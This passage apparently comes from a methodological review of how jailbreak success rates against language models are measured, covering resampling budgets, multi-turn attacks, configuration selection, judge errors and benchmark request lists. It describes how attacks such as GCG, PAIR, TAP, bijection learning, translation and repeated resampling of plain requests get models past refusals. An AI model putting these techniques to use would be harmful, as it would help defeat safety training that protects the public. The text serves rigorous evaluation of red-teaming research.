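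The formula also applies to one request at a time, so using a test set's average for p can give a badly wrong result. If the one-shot rate is 20 percent because every request has a 20 percent chance of success, 50 responses per request will produce at least one success on practically every request. But if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate will still be 20 percent after 50 responses.

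Estimating p separately for each request improves the predictions, but they can still be too low. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 responses for each of 159 requests and used them to predict the best-of-1,000 rate for three attacks on two models, with two judges. The formula's predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average, and none was too high. They were low because 100 responses often miss rare successes. For example, a request with a true success probability of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of producing no success in 100 responses. The formula then gives it a zero chance of success, although 1,000 responses would almost certainly include at least one.

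Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by estimating how success probabilities are spread across the requests. In their model, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵅ. When many requests have a success probability close to zero, α is small and this share falls slowly. Because α differs between attacks, their ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained prompt generator, but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

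### Plain requests as a baseline

The comparison between 392 responses and one, mentioned earlier, involved Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how the model picks its words, without changing the request. Its developers generated eight responses under each of 49 settings and reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They reported 0.31 from a single response for GCG, an attack that computes a string of characters to add to the request. If every request were equally easy to break, a success probability of 0.6 percent per response would produce a rate of 0.89 in 392 tries.

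Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings it produced before its final one. They did not run that test, but they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting. GCG's rate was 0.31, so it may well be the better attack when each gets one response, though the two figures come from different experiments.

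Higher temperatures raised the best-of-49 rate. They made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. These changes roughly canceled out in the one-shot average, but over 49 tries a small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain came from combining varied responses with many attempts, and that the settings themselves did not make the model more vulnerable.

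Chouldechova and colleagues then applied the same idea to a large published comparison of 17 jailbreaks. That study had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent the plain requests only once, which gave a baseline success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B. When they sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak had reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

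The gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is only a rough measure of what the best jailbreak adds, because the resampling used a different judge and a temperature of 2.0. That temperature is far above normal and can produce incoherent text that a judge may mistake for a success. The paper also describes the setup inconsistently, giving the 7B model and 50 responses in the main text but the 13B model and 49 in an appendix. However, resampling can succeed without an extreme temperature. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models, and succeeded on half of the requests under their strictest judge. None of the eight jailbreaks they tested on that model did as well under the same judge, though all had far fewer responses to choose from.

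A paper that reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak should also report the rate for K plain requests. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the rate comes from the jailbreak and how much from the retries.

### Attacks under equal budgets

Several recent papers give competing attacks the same number of attempts. The broadest test is in *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which reran 11 attacks and counted every response from the target model, including refusals. It counts responses because every attack needs them, and because commercial services cap usage and watch for abuse.

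The ranking of attacks depended on how many calls each was allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, in which a second language model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5 percent for random changes to the text. Within 100 calls, random changes succeeded on 96.0 percent and TAP on 91.5 percent. Averaged over five models, random changes succeeded on 81.3 percent of requests within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that rely on a second language model.

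The random method did much worse on newer commercial models. With 20 calls per request, it succeeded on 7 percent of requests on GPT-5, 2 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP, a more elaborate attack, succeeded on 50, 12 and 43 percent. He and colleagues kept the target models at temperature 0, so they did not test resampling the same prompt. Even so, these figures suggest that the Llama 2 result may not hold for current models.

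Extra attempts also seem to raise success rates most on the models that are hardest to attack. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a new attack's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 14 percent with five calls to 31 percent with 40. On five open models, the attack averaged 84.4 percent with ten calls, and increasing the number to 40 added only 2.4 points.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can use different amounts of computation. In *Fair ASR*, the attack that needed the fewest target calls, about four per request, made many calls to its own helper model. Two other 2026 papers count all the computation instead, but He and colleagues object that outsiders can only estimate this for closed models and that services limit calls, not computation. The reruns in *Jailbreak Foundry* kept each attack's published budget, so they don't show which attack is better when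 all have the same budget.

### Conversations and retries

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation, which makes attempts harder to count. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded 86 percent of the time over five turns and 35 percent in a single turn. It attributes the gain to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies, but retries alone could account for much of it. Five independent tries at 35 percent each would succeed 88 percent of the time if all requests were equally hard, and probably less in practice because requests differ in difficulty.

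Cutting the budget shows how much some of these attacks depend on it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, first ran five multi-turn attacks much as their developers had, with up to 50 exchanges per request. They then allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On GPT-5, the success rate of one attack, Chain of Attack, fell from 81.1 to 45.9 percent, and that of another, X-Teaming, fell from 56.6 to 31.8. Crescendo, which steers a conversation step by step under one fixed strategy, stayed at about 24 percent. The attacks that lost most were those that backtrack, restart or switch strategy when a conversation goes badly. (Each attack kept its own judge, so these changes are more informative than the ranking.)

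Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of adding variety: working through a prepared list of different strategies, and running a single strategy repeatedly with some randomness. The single strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The list took longer but ended at about the same level. A long list of strategies may therefore succeed partly because it allows many runs.

There is also evidence that the conversation format itself helps attacks succeed. When *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt each, multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single-turn adversarial prompts with the same harmful aims. But one attempt at a six-turn conversation still draws six responses from the model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by limiting conversations to five turns and allowing single-turn attacks roughly as many calls.

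These studies compare conversations with other attacks. To measure how much the conversation itself contributes to success, a team would also need to send the plain request once for each response the model gives in the conversation.

### The best setting, the average and the union

Trying another configuration also gives an attack another chance. In their paper on single configurations, Maple and colleagues propose reporting two numbers alongside the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average configuration, as a share of the best:

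VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if every configuration does equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. The other number is union coverage, defined earlier.

The attack mentioned earlier is bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples and then asks the harmful question in that code. The team varied how many letters the code changed and how many examples the model saw, with six values for each, and ran all 36 configurations on the same 100 requests. On Mistral-7B, the model in the earlier example, the best configuration broke 81 percent of the requests, the average configuration broke 15.9 percent, and all 36 together broke every one. VSM is therefore (81 − 15.9)/81, or 0.80. The headline rate of 81 percent is about five times the average and 19 points below what an attacker would reach by trying every configuration.

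| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best (%) | Mean (%) | VSM | Union coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69 | 39.7 | 0.43 | 88 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75 | 51.6 | 0.31 | 93 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81 | 15.9 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52 | 7.1 | 0.86 | 85 |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 43 |

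By the paper's own definitions, the best configuration on Mistral-7B leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it encodes nothing. The paper does not discuss this. The six configurations of this kind average 66 percent and together succeed on 95 of the 100 requests. The 30 that use a code average 6 percent, and none exceeds 28 percent. The paper does not report how often Mistral-7B answers the plain requests, and that baseline may account for much of the 81 percent.

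VSM also depends on which configurations the researchers include. Adding codes that the model can't follow would lower the average and raise VSM without changing the attack. The fivefold gap is therefore specific to these 36 configurations, and someone who knew the attack well would not choose among them at random.

Union coverage has a different problem, which is that testing 36 configurations also means making 36 tries at each request. With three rounds of rewriting, PAIR's three templates broke 53, 55 and 69 percent of the requests on Mistral-7B, and together they broke 88 percent. Maple and colleagues take this as evidence that the templates complement each other. But three independent attempts with those success rates would break about 93 percent (1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31), so the extra tries alone could explain the gain. Running the best template three times would help separate the two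 explanations, but Maple and colleagues did not include that control.

Some papers do report how much the settings matter. Maple and colleagues note that the original papers on PAIR and bijection learning both showed results for several settings. They also say the paper on CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, reported that the success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24 to 74 percent when the programming language changed from Python to Go.

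Settings outside the attack can change the success rate too. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with and without a standing instruction to be harmless, and with and without a template specifying how the model should begin its answer. They found that small changes to the prompt could shift success rates significantly. Only 10 percent of the 40 safety evaluation papers they reviewed used statistical methods to analyze success rates in more depth.

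### Which rate to use

A fair comparison of two attacks should give their success rates at several equal budgets, because the ranking can reverse as the budget changes. A company that suspends accounts after a few harmful prompts can learn most from a best-of-K rate with K near that limit. Someone who has downloaded an open model can retry indefinitely, so a large K and the union are more realistic for open models. One-shot rates better estimate how often an attack will work for people who try it only once.

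A best-of-K rate also measures what an attacker can do only if the attacker can recognize the successful response. That is easy with a phishing website. But someone who asks for a chemical procedure because they don't know it may be unable to tell which of 392 answers is correct, so the rate overstates what that person can do.

Tuning an attack on the test requests can be legitimate. Some attacks search for a new prompt for every request, so the search is part of the attack and should count toward its budget. Tuning becomes overfitting when researchers choose the setting that scored best on a list of requests and then present that score as the rate to expect on other requests. Chouldechova and colleagues treat scores on the tuning requests and scores on new requests as different quantities.

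In the Mistral-7B test, picking the best configuration probably inflated the result only slightly. The top two configurations scored 81 and 80 percent, each with a standard error of about four points. If they are really equally good, picking the higher score adds about two points on average, which can't explain the gap between 81 and 15.9 percent.

Choosing the setting on separate requests, as MLCommons did, removes this bias, but a tester who uses too few requests can still choose the wrong attack. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) considers an attacker who tries every known jailbreak on a few requests and uses the most successful one on the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the paper reports that it was easy to find an ordering of the requests in which an inferior jailbreak did best on the first few. A tester who chose that jailbreak would report a lower success rate than the best available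 one could achieve.

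## Whether a judged success is a real one

A judged success is often not a real one if the judge only checks whether the model refused. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0 percent when judged with a list of refusal phrases and 2.7 percent when judged by a language model with a scoring rubric. In several tests, the better judges agreed with people on about nine in ten responses. Their errors included missing real successes and counting false ones.

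### How judges decide

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no computation and gives the same verdict every time. But it does not check whether the response contains any relevant harmful information, as Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Judges of this kind were the most common in the 37 jailbreak papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed.

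Trained classifiers learn from labeled examples, and some detect toxic language in general. That is a poor test of whether an attack succeeded, because a model can be rude without answering the request and can give a dangerous answer in neutral language. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests and testing tools, checks whether the response is an instance of the particular behavior requested.

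Researchers can also instruct an ordinary language model to act as the judge. They may ask it for one overall verdict or give it a rubric for scoring separate qualities. JADES, a recent judge, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

Human labels are the standard for all of these judges, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and labelers sometimes disagree. Two experts who labeled 700 responses for Huang and colleagues agreed on 93 percent of them, so a judge that agrees with one expert 93 percent of the time does about as well as a second expert would.

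### StrongREJECT and the Scots Gaelic claim

The Scots Gaelic jailbreak that failed Souly and colleagues' retest comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), which reported a 43 percent success rate.

Souly and colleagues list the paper among those that count any response without an explicit refusal as a success, which seems a little unfair. The paper's annotation guidelines required a successful response to stay on topic and either encourage the harmful intent or propose at least one action that would bring the user closer to the goal. Nonsense caused by bad translation went into a separate "unclear" category. Still, a response could propose one such action without being much use to a bomb-maker. The two teams may have disagreed partly about how much help a response must give to count as a success.

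StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, asks a language model whether the response refuses, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales of 1 to 5. It rescales the last two marks to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A non-refusal with marks of 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63. A willing but empty answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

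To compare judges, the team had five people grade 1,361 responses and took the median grade as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, a refusal word list scored responses 0.48 too high on average. The judge from the PAIR attack was 0.15 too high, and OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were within 0.03. The word list tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

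The team then used StrongREJECT to score 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 and the next best 0.55, while the others scored 0.40 or less.

### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to test their claim that effective jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. This is hard to test on an ordinary model, because a poor answer might reflect reluctance. So they tried the jailbreaks on Dolphin, which had been trained to drop its safety behavior and would answer without a jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that avoided the most refusals on ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

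Later results are less consistent. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used models trained to refuse questions on subjects with checkable answers, such as school math, and measured their accuracy after a jailbreak made them answer. PAIR cut accuracy on math problems by up to 91 percent, while some other methods did not reduce accuracy. The paper found no clear link between an attack's success rate and the loss of accuracy. Souly and colleagues, however, consider PAIR one of two effective jailbreaks. The results may differ because the requests Souly and colleagues used need only easily found facts, whereas one wrong step ruins the solution to a math problem.

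The problem also seems to be shrinking as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks at maximum thinking effort. The study covers one family of models, and most of its jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that guard the public versions. If the pattern holds elsewhere, current models are more likely than those of 2024 to give a useful answer when they don't refuse, and lenient judges should overstate attack success by less.

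### From 90 percent to 30

GuidedBench, the checklist test by Huang and colleagues, lists an average of 4.3 points to look for in each answer. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts by genetic search, got the highest score, the roughly 30 percent mentioned earlier. It scored 17 percent on Llama 2 7B and 42 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

The fall from claims of more than 90 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because the checklist gives partial credit. An attack that supplied 30 percent of the points for every request would score 30 percent, but a judge that required only one point would give it 100 percent. An average of 30 percent could mean that anywhere from 30 to 100 percent of responses contain at least one point, and that anywhere from 0 to 30 percent contain all of them. The team also replaced or rewrote most of the requests so that models would refuse them without an attack.

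A cleaner test by the same team applied several judges to responses that had failed in recognizable ways. The word list counted as successes 88 percent of the responses that merely rephrased the request and 74 percent of the garbled ones. The corresponding figures were 64 and 36 percent for the HarmBench classifier, 17 and 11 percent for StrongREJECT, and 5 and 4 percent for the checklist. A language model had picked out these failures, and a few contained some harmful information, so not every "success" was a mistake. But a judge that passes most garbled text will overstate the success rate of any attack that garbles the model's output.

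### Eight attacks under three judges

The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues shows how the choice of judge affects the ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The three judges were a refusal word list, the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. The rates below combine the three target models, so each attack has 150 cases.

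| Attack | Word list (%) | Classifier (%) | Rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Example dialogues | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

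The top three attacks under the word list all rank in the bottom half under the rubric. Translation does worse under the rubric than sending the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to translated requests and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

The classifier differs from the word list in more than strictness. It rated none of DeepInception's attempts as successes, while the rubric rated 37.3 percent as successes. The classifier was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, so it may measure something other than attack success, or the fictional setting may have caused it to misclassify the answers.

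The ranking also changed when the judge stayed the same. On Vicuna, under the rubric, repeated rewriting initially beat DeepInception by 64 to 32 percent, but it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five, DeepInception won by 66 to 16 percent. That change also cut the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

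The judges disagreed just as widely when there was no attack. In the resampling experiment described earlier, Llama 2 answered each plain request 100 times. The word list counted all 50 requests as broken, but none when the model answered only once. The classifier counted 80 percent, the rubric 50 percent, and a manual check about 42 percent. Some of the responses that the word list counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

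Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that their differences are statistically significant, and they did not repeat the full experiment. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting, and the manual check relied on one author's subjective judgment. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR. It gave the persuasion attack on Vicuna a perfect score for all 50 requests, which looks suspicious. It is not fully clear which responses each judge received.

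These are good reasons not to treat 52.7 percent as the true rate for persuasion. They matter much less for translation, where the judges differ by 93 points and the reason is clear from the responses. Under the rubric, the judge must also give the higher mark when in doubt, so the 2.7 percent is unlikely to be the result of harsh instructions.

### From judge errors to a distorted rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors when an attack gets one response per request. Let α be the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The expected ASR is then

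E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, an attack that really succeeds 5 percent of the time will have an average reported success rate of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 23.5 percent. An attack that really succeeds 60 percent of the time will average 62 percent. The judge's errors inflate the weak attack's rate almost fivefold but barely change the strong one's, because the weak attack produces many more failures that can be misjudged as successes.

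Above a true rate of about 67 percent, this judge understates the attack's success rate. A reported 80 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 86 percent. A judge with the same TPR would need an FPR of about 0.76 to turn a true rate of 30 percent into a reported 80 percent. Word lists reach that FPR on some kinds of failed response, but the better judges stay far below it on ordinary sets of responses. Errors by a reasonably good judge are therefore unlikely to explain a published one-shot rate of 80 percent or more.

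False successes accumulate when an attack gets many tries. With a false positive rate of 2 percent, 50 independent tries have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false success. In practice, a judge may keep making the same mistake on the same few requests, which would make that chance lower. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that randomly changes the prompt and keeps the best of many responses had the highest success rate of the attacks compared on one small model. After the team corrected for false successes, it had the lowest.

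Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate, 50 percent, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. If the judge tends to miss successes on one model and count failures as successes on the other, the reported rates can be 46 and 60 percent. They also cite a published attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with scores of 64 and 36 percent.

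### How accurate the judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 HarmBench responses. People counted about 45 percent of the responses as harmful. Precision is the share of a judge's successes that people also counted as successes, and recall is another name for the TPR.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses counted as successes (%) |
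|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

*The last column follows from the figures that Gao reports.*

The same responses would give an ASR of 53 percent or 3 percent, depending on the judge. The classifier overstated the rate by about eight points, while the three chat models understated it, two of them drastically. But the chat models are small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the results are weak evidence about the large models that many papers use as judges. Gao also found that harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer could often make the chat models miss it.

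Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the classifier, whose precision was 0.835, this gives 44 percent, close to the human figure. But precision depends on the share of responses that are real successes. If only 5 percent of the responses were harmful, the same classifier would label about 20 percent as successes, and only about a quarter of those would be real. Multiplying by 0.835 would still give a rate more than three times too high. A team therefore has to measure precision on its own responses, as Gao recommends.

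Two other studies seem to contradict each other on how good judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels and concluded that judges do little better than chance on the output of attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on two labeled sets and found that JADES was 92 percent accurate on one set and 95 percent on the other, while StrongREJECT was 90 and 93 percent accurate.

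Much of the difference probably comes from the responses each study used. The first study showed people only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as harmful. The result is therefore relevant to attacks that search for high-scoring responses, but it does not mean that half of all verdicts are wrong. The second study may instead overstate JADES's accuracy, because JADES's developers also created one of the study's two test sets. But JADES also came first on the other set, which contained no outright refusals.

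A judge that makes many mistakes can still report a nearly correct rate if the mistakes cancel out. On the set without refusals, people counted 73 of 330 responses as successes. By the study's figures, the judge from JailbreakBench missed about 18 of these and wrongly counted about 30 others, so it would have reported 26 percent instead of 22 percent.

### Real successes that judges miss

Judges can err in both directions, so a published success rate may also be too low. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a panel of three automated judges agreed with people on 89.0 percent of 600 responses. The panel counted fewer than 5 percent of failures as successes on every model, but it missed 33 percent of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 percent in cybersecurity. At those error rates, a true success rate of 60 percent in biology would be measured as roughly 42 percent.

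Word lists can also miss successes, because a model may apologize or add a warning and then answer anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of a persuasion attack in which scoring with a word list gave a success rate of zero on every model, while another judge gave rates of up to 43 percent.

Other audits found errors only in the attacker's favor. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, checked samples of its judges' verdicts against records of what the agents had done, and every disagreement was an attack wrongly judged successful. A judge may be less likely to overlook a successful attack on an agent than one that produces a long written answer, because the agent either performs the forbidden action or does not.

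The other reply is that a stricter rubric measures something different. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer would help someone, which makes sense for a request about explosives. But a threatening message can do harm without anyone following instructions. A company may also want to know whether its safety training made the model refuse. For that purpose, even a useless attempt to comply is a failure, and a judge that scores it as zero understates the problem. A low score under StrongREJECT or GuidedBench therefore does not prove that the original rate was false by its own definition.

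This defense does not justify the word-list rate for translation, because a model that translates a request back into English has neither helped the attacker nor tried to.

### How much of the inflation is scoring

Scoring can account for most of the measured inflation in papers that use word lists. Across the eight attacks in the October 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the average rate was 68.3 percent under the word list and 26.8 percent under the rubric. The attacks, requests and models were the same, so the difference in scoring explains the gap of about 41 points without any hidden failures. The reruns in *Jailbreak Foundry* would mostly have missed this kind of inflation, because a rerun scored by a lenient judge reproduces the inflated rate.

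For papers that use a good classifier or rubric and allow one response per request, the error is probably closer to ten points and can raise or lower the reported success rate. It can be much larger if the attack is weak or gets many tries.

None of this shows how many failures went unpublished, or how often a team tried several judges and reported the one that gave the highest success rate. But the papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed usually used word lists to judge success, so a team could have inflated its rate by tens of points just by following common practice.

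## Which requests and which models are tested

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate applies only to the requests and model tested. Most attack papers take their requests from a few public lists, and the best known contains many near-duplicates. The choice of model can matter even more, as the low rates on GPT-OSS 120B suggested.

### The common lists

The developers of GCG released AdvBench in 2023. It contains 520 short harmful instructions, although *SEMA* (2026) points out that AdvBench's own paper gives the number as 500. Many of the instructions ask for the same thing in slightly different words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every request with every other and found that more than 45 percent had a near-duplicate, with a similarity of at least 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent of the requests were unique, compared with nearly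 94 percent of an equally large sample of school math problems.

*Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counted 24 AdvBench requests about making a bomb. An attack that works on one of these will probably work on most of the others, so together they can move the success rate by almost five points. Duplicates don't consistently raise or lower the success rate, but they make it less precise than it would be with the same number of distinct requests.

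Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled *HarmBench*, a more varied set of 510 requests. Of these, 200 resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted material, 100 come with background text and 110 come with an image. They set aside 100 requests for development and asked researchers not to tune attacks or defenses on the other 410. HarmBench has fewer duplicates than AdvBench, about 16 percent at the 0.85 threshold. Researchers often use only part of it. For example, *SEMA* left out the copyright and background-text requests.

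Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose 100 harmful requests for *JailbreakBench* and checked that each was unique and that a model could fulfill it in text. They added 100 harmless requests on the same topics to catch models that refuse anything that sounds suspicious. Only 55 of the harmful requests are new, while 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a related competition. Because the lists overlap, an attack that does well on all three has not passed three independent tests.

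### What 50 requests can show

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, and used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests to avoid the duplicates in the full set. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) uses the same subset because it was, according to the paper, the most common benchmark in earlier work on black-box jailbreaks, which need no access to a model's inner workings. Nguyen and colleagues also used it. Convenience may partly explain why researchers keep using the subset, since Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* that researchers cite safety benchmarks more when the code runs without changes.

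Testing an attack on 50 requests gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. If the attack succeeds on 25 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 64 percent. For 45 successes it runs from 78 to 97 percent, and for 50 it still extends down to 93 percent.

Comparing two attacks on the same 50 requests is more precise, because both face the same mix of easy and hard ones. Suppose a new attack breaks everything that an old one broke, plus k more. If the two are really equally good, each of those k requests could just as easily have gone the other way, so the probability that all of them favor the same attack is

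2 × (1/2)ᵏ

This is 6.3 percent for five requests and 3.1 percent for six. By the usual 5 percent standard, a lead must therefore be at least six requests, or 12 percentage points, to count as significant. If an attack already breaks 45 of the 50 requests, a later attack can lead by at most five, so it can't be shown to be better on that list. With 100 requests, a lead of six percentage points can be enough.

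The real uncertainty is larger, because these calculations treat the requests as a random sample of those that attackers would make. Beyer and colleagues doubt that real requests resemble the short, repetitive English ones in the public lists. They also found papers that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and say that researchers often explain poorly, or not at all, how they chose the subset. Researchers could therefore have chosen convenient requests, though this doesn't show that any did.

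The PAIR paper gives an idea of how much can change with the list. It reports results on both the AdvBench subset and JailbreakBench:

| Attack and target model | AdvBench subset (%) | JailbreakBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 13B | 100 | 88 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 62 | 48 |
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B | 10 | 4 |
| GCG, Vicuna 13B | 98 | 56 |
| GCG, Llama 2 7B | 54 | 2 |

The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the helper model that PAIR used, so the list may explain only part of each drop. Still, a reader who saw only the AdvBench figures would think GCG a serious threat to Llama 2, rather than the failure that the other figures suggest.

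### Requests that need no attack

Some lists contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests used in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks mentioned earlier. Its developers had written ten requests for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. With no attack and one response per request, 31 percent of Llama 2 7B's responses and 52 percent of Vicuna 7B's counted as successes. In some categories, such as adult content, the figure was between 80 and 94 percent on certain models.

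The requests suggest that such figures don't mean the models were very unsafe. One is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that the comparison had cited. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The comparison had nevertheless presented success rates above 80 percent in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's explicit ban.

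The effect on a success rate is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of requests that the model answers anyway and q the share of the remaining requests that the attack breaks. If the attack doesn't spoil any of the answers that the model would have given without it,

ASR = b + (1 − b) × q

An attack that works on 60 percent of the requests a model would otherwise refuse will score 81 percent if the model already answers 52 percent of the test requests without an attack (b = 0.52), but 62 percent if it answers only 4 percent (b = 0.04). This gap appears even when every failure is reported and the judge makes no mistakes.

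AdvBench mostly avoids the problem of requests that succeed without an attack. Across the ten models that Golchin and Wetter tested, plain requests succeeded 3.9 percent of the time on AdvBench and 10.6 percent on HarmBench. But an average can hide a model that answers many plain requests. Under the rubric that Nguyen and colleagues used, Vicuna answered 24 percent of the 50 plain AdvBench requests, while Llama 2 and Qwen3 answered none. A paper therefore needs to report the success rate of plain requests for each target model, even when it uses a reputable list.

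### Choosing requests by outcome

A team can also select requests based on how models respond to them. Maple and colleagues did this openly for the MLCommons benchmark. They sent about 12,000 public test prompts to 12 models. Within each category of harm, they kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and took the top 75. Two people then chose 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks.

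The first rule removes requests that practically every model refuses, which may also be the hardest to jailbreak. The ranking removes requests that most models answer anyway, where a jailbreak can add little. The remaining requests are ones that most models refuse and a few answer. Jailbreaks should look more effective on these than on a random sample, so the benchmark's average rise of less than eight points, if anything, overstates their effect.

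Selection of this kind also affects the plain requests. Every prompt that was kept had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of the 12 screening models, or 17 percent, but the eight models in the final test gave unsafe responses to 11 percent of the plain requests. The gap may exist because the models were different, though some prompts were probably kept because of an unusual response or a judge's mistake that did not recur.

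Maple and colleagues say that their requests are not a random sample of each type of harm. The benchmark's rates therefore don't measure how often models mishandle, for example, requests about violent crime in general. Readers can still use the rates to compare models, because the screening used plain requests and did not select the ones on which a particular jailbreak had worked. Dropping the requests on which an attack had failed, as in the invented example of the shortened list, would be much more misleading.

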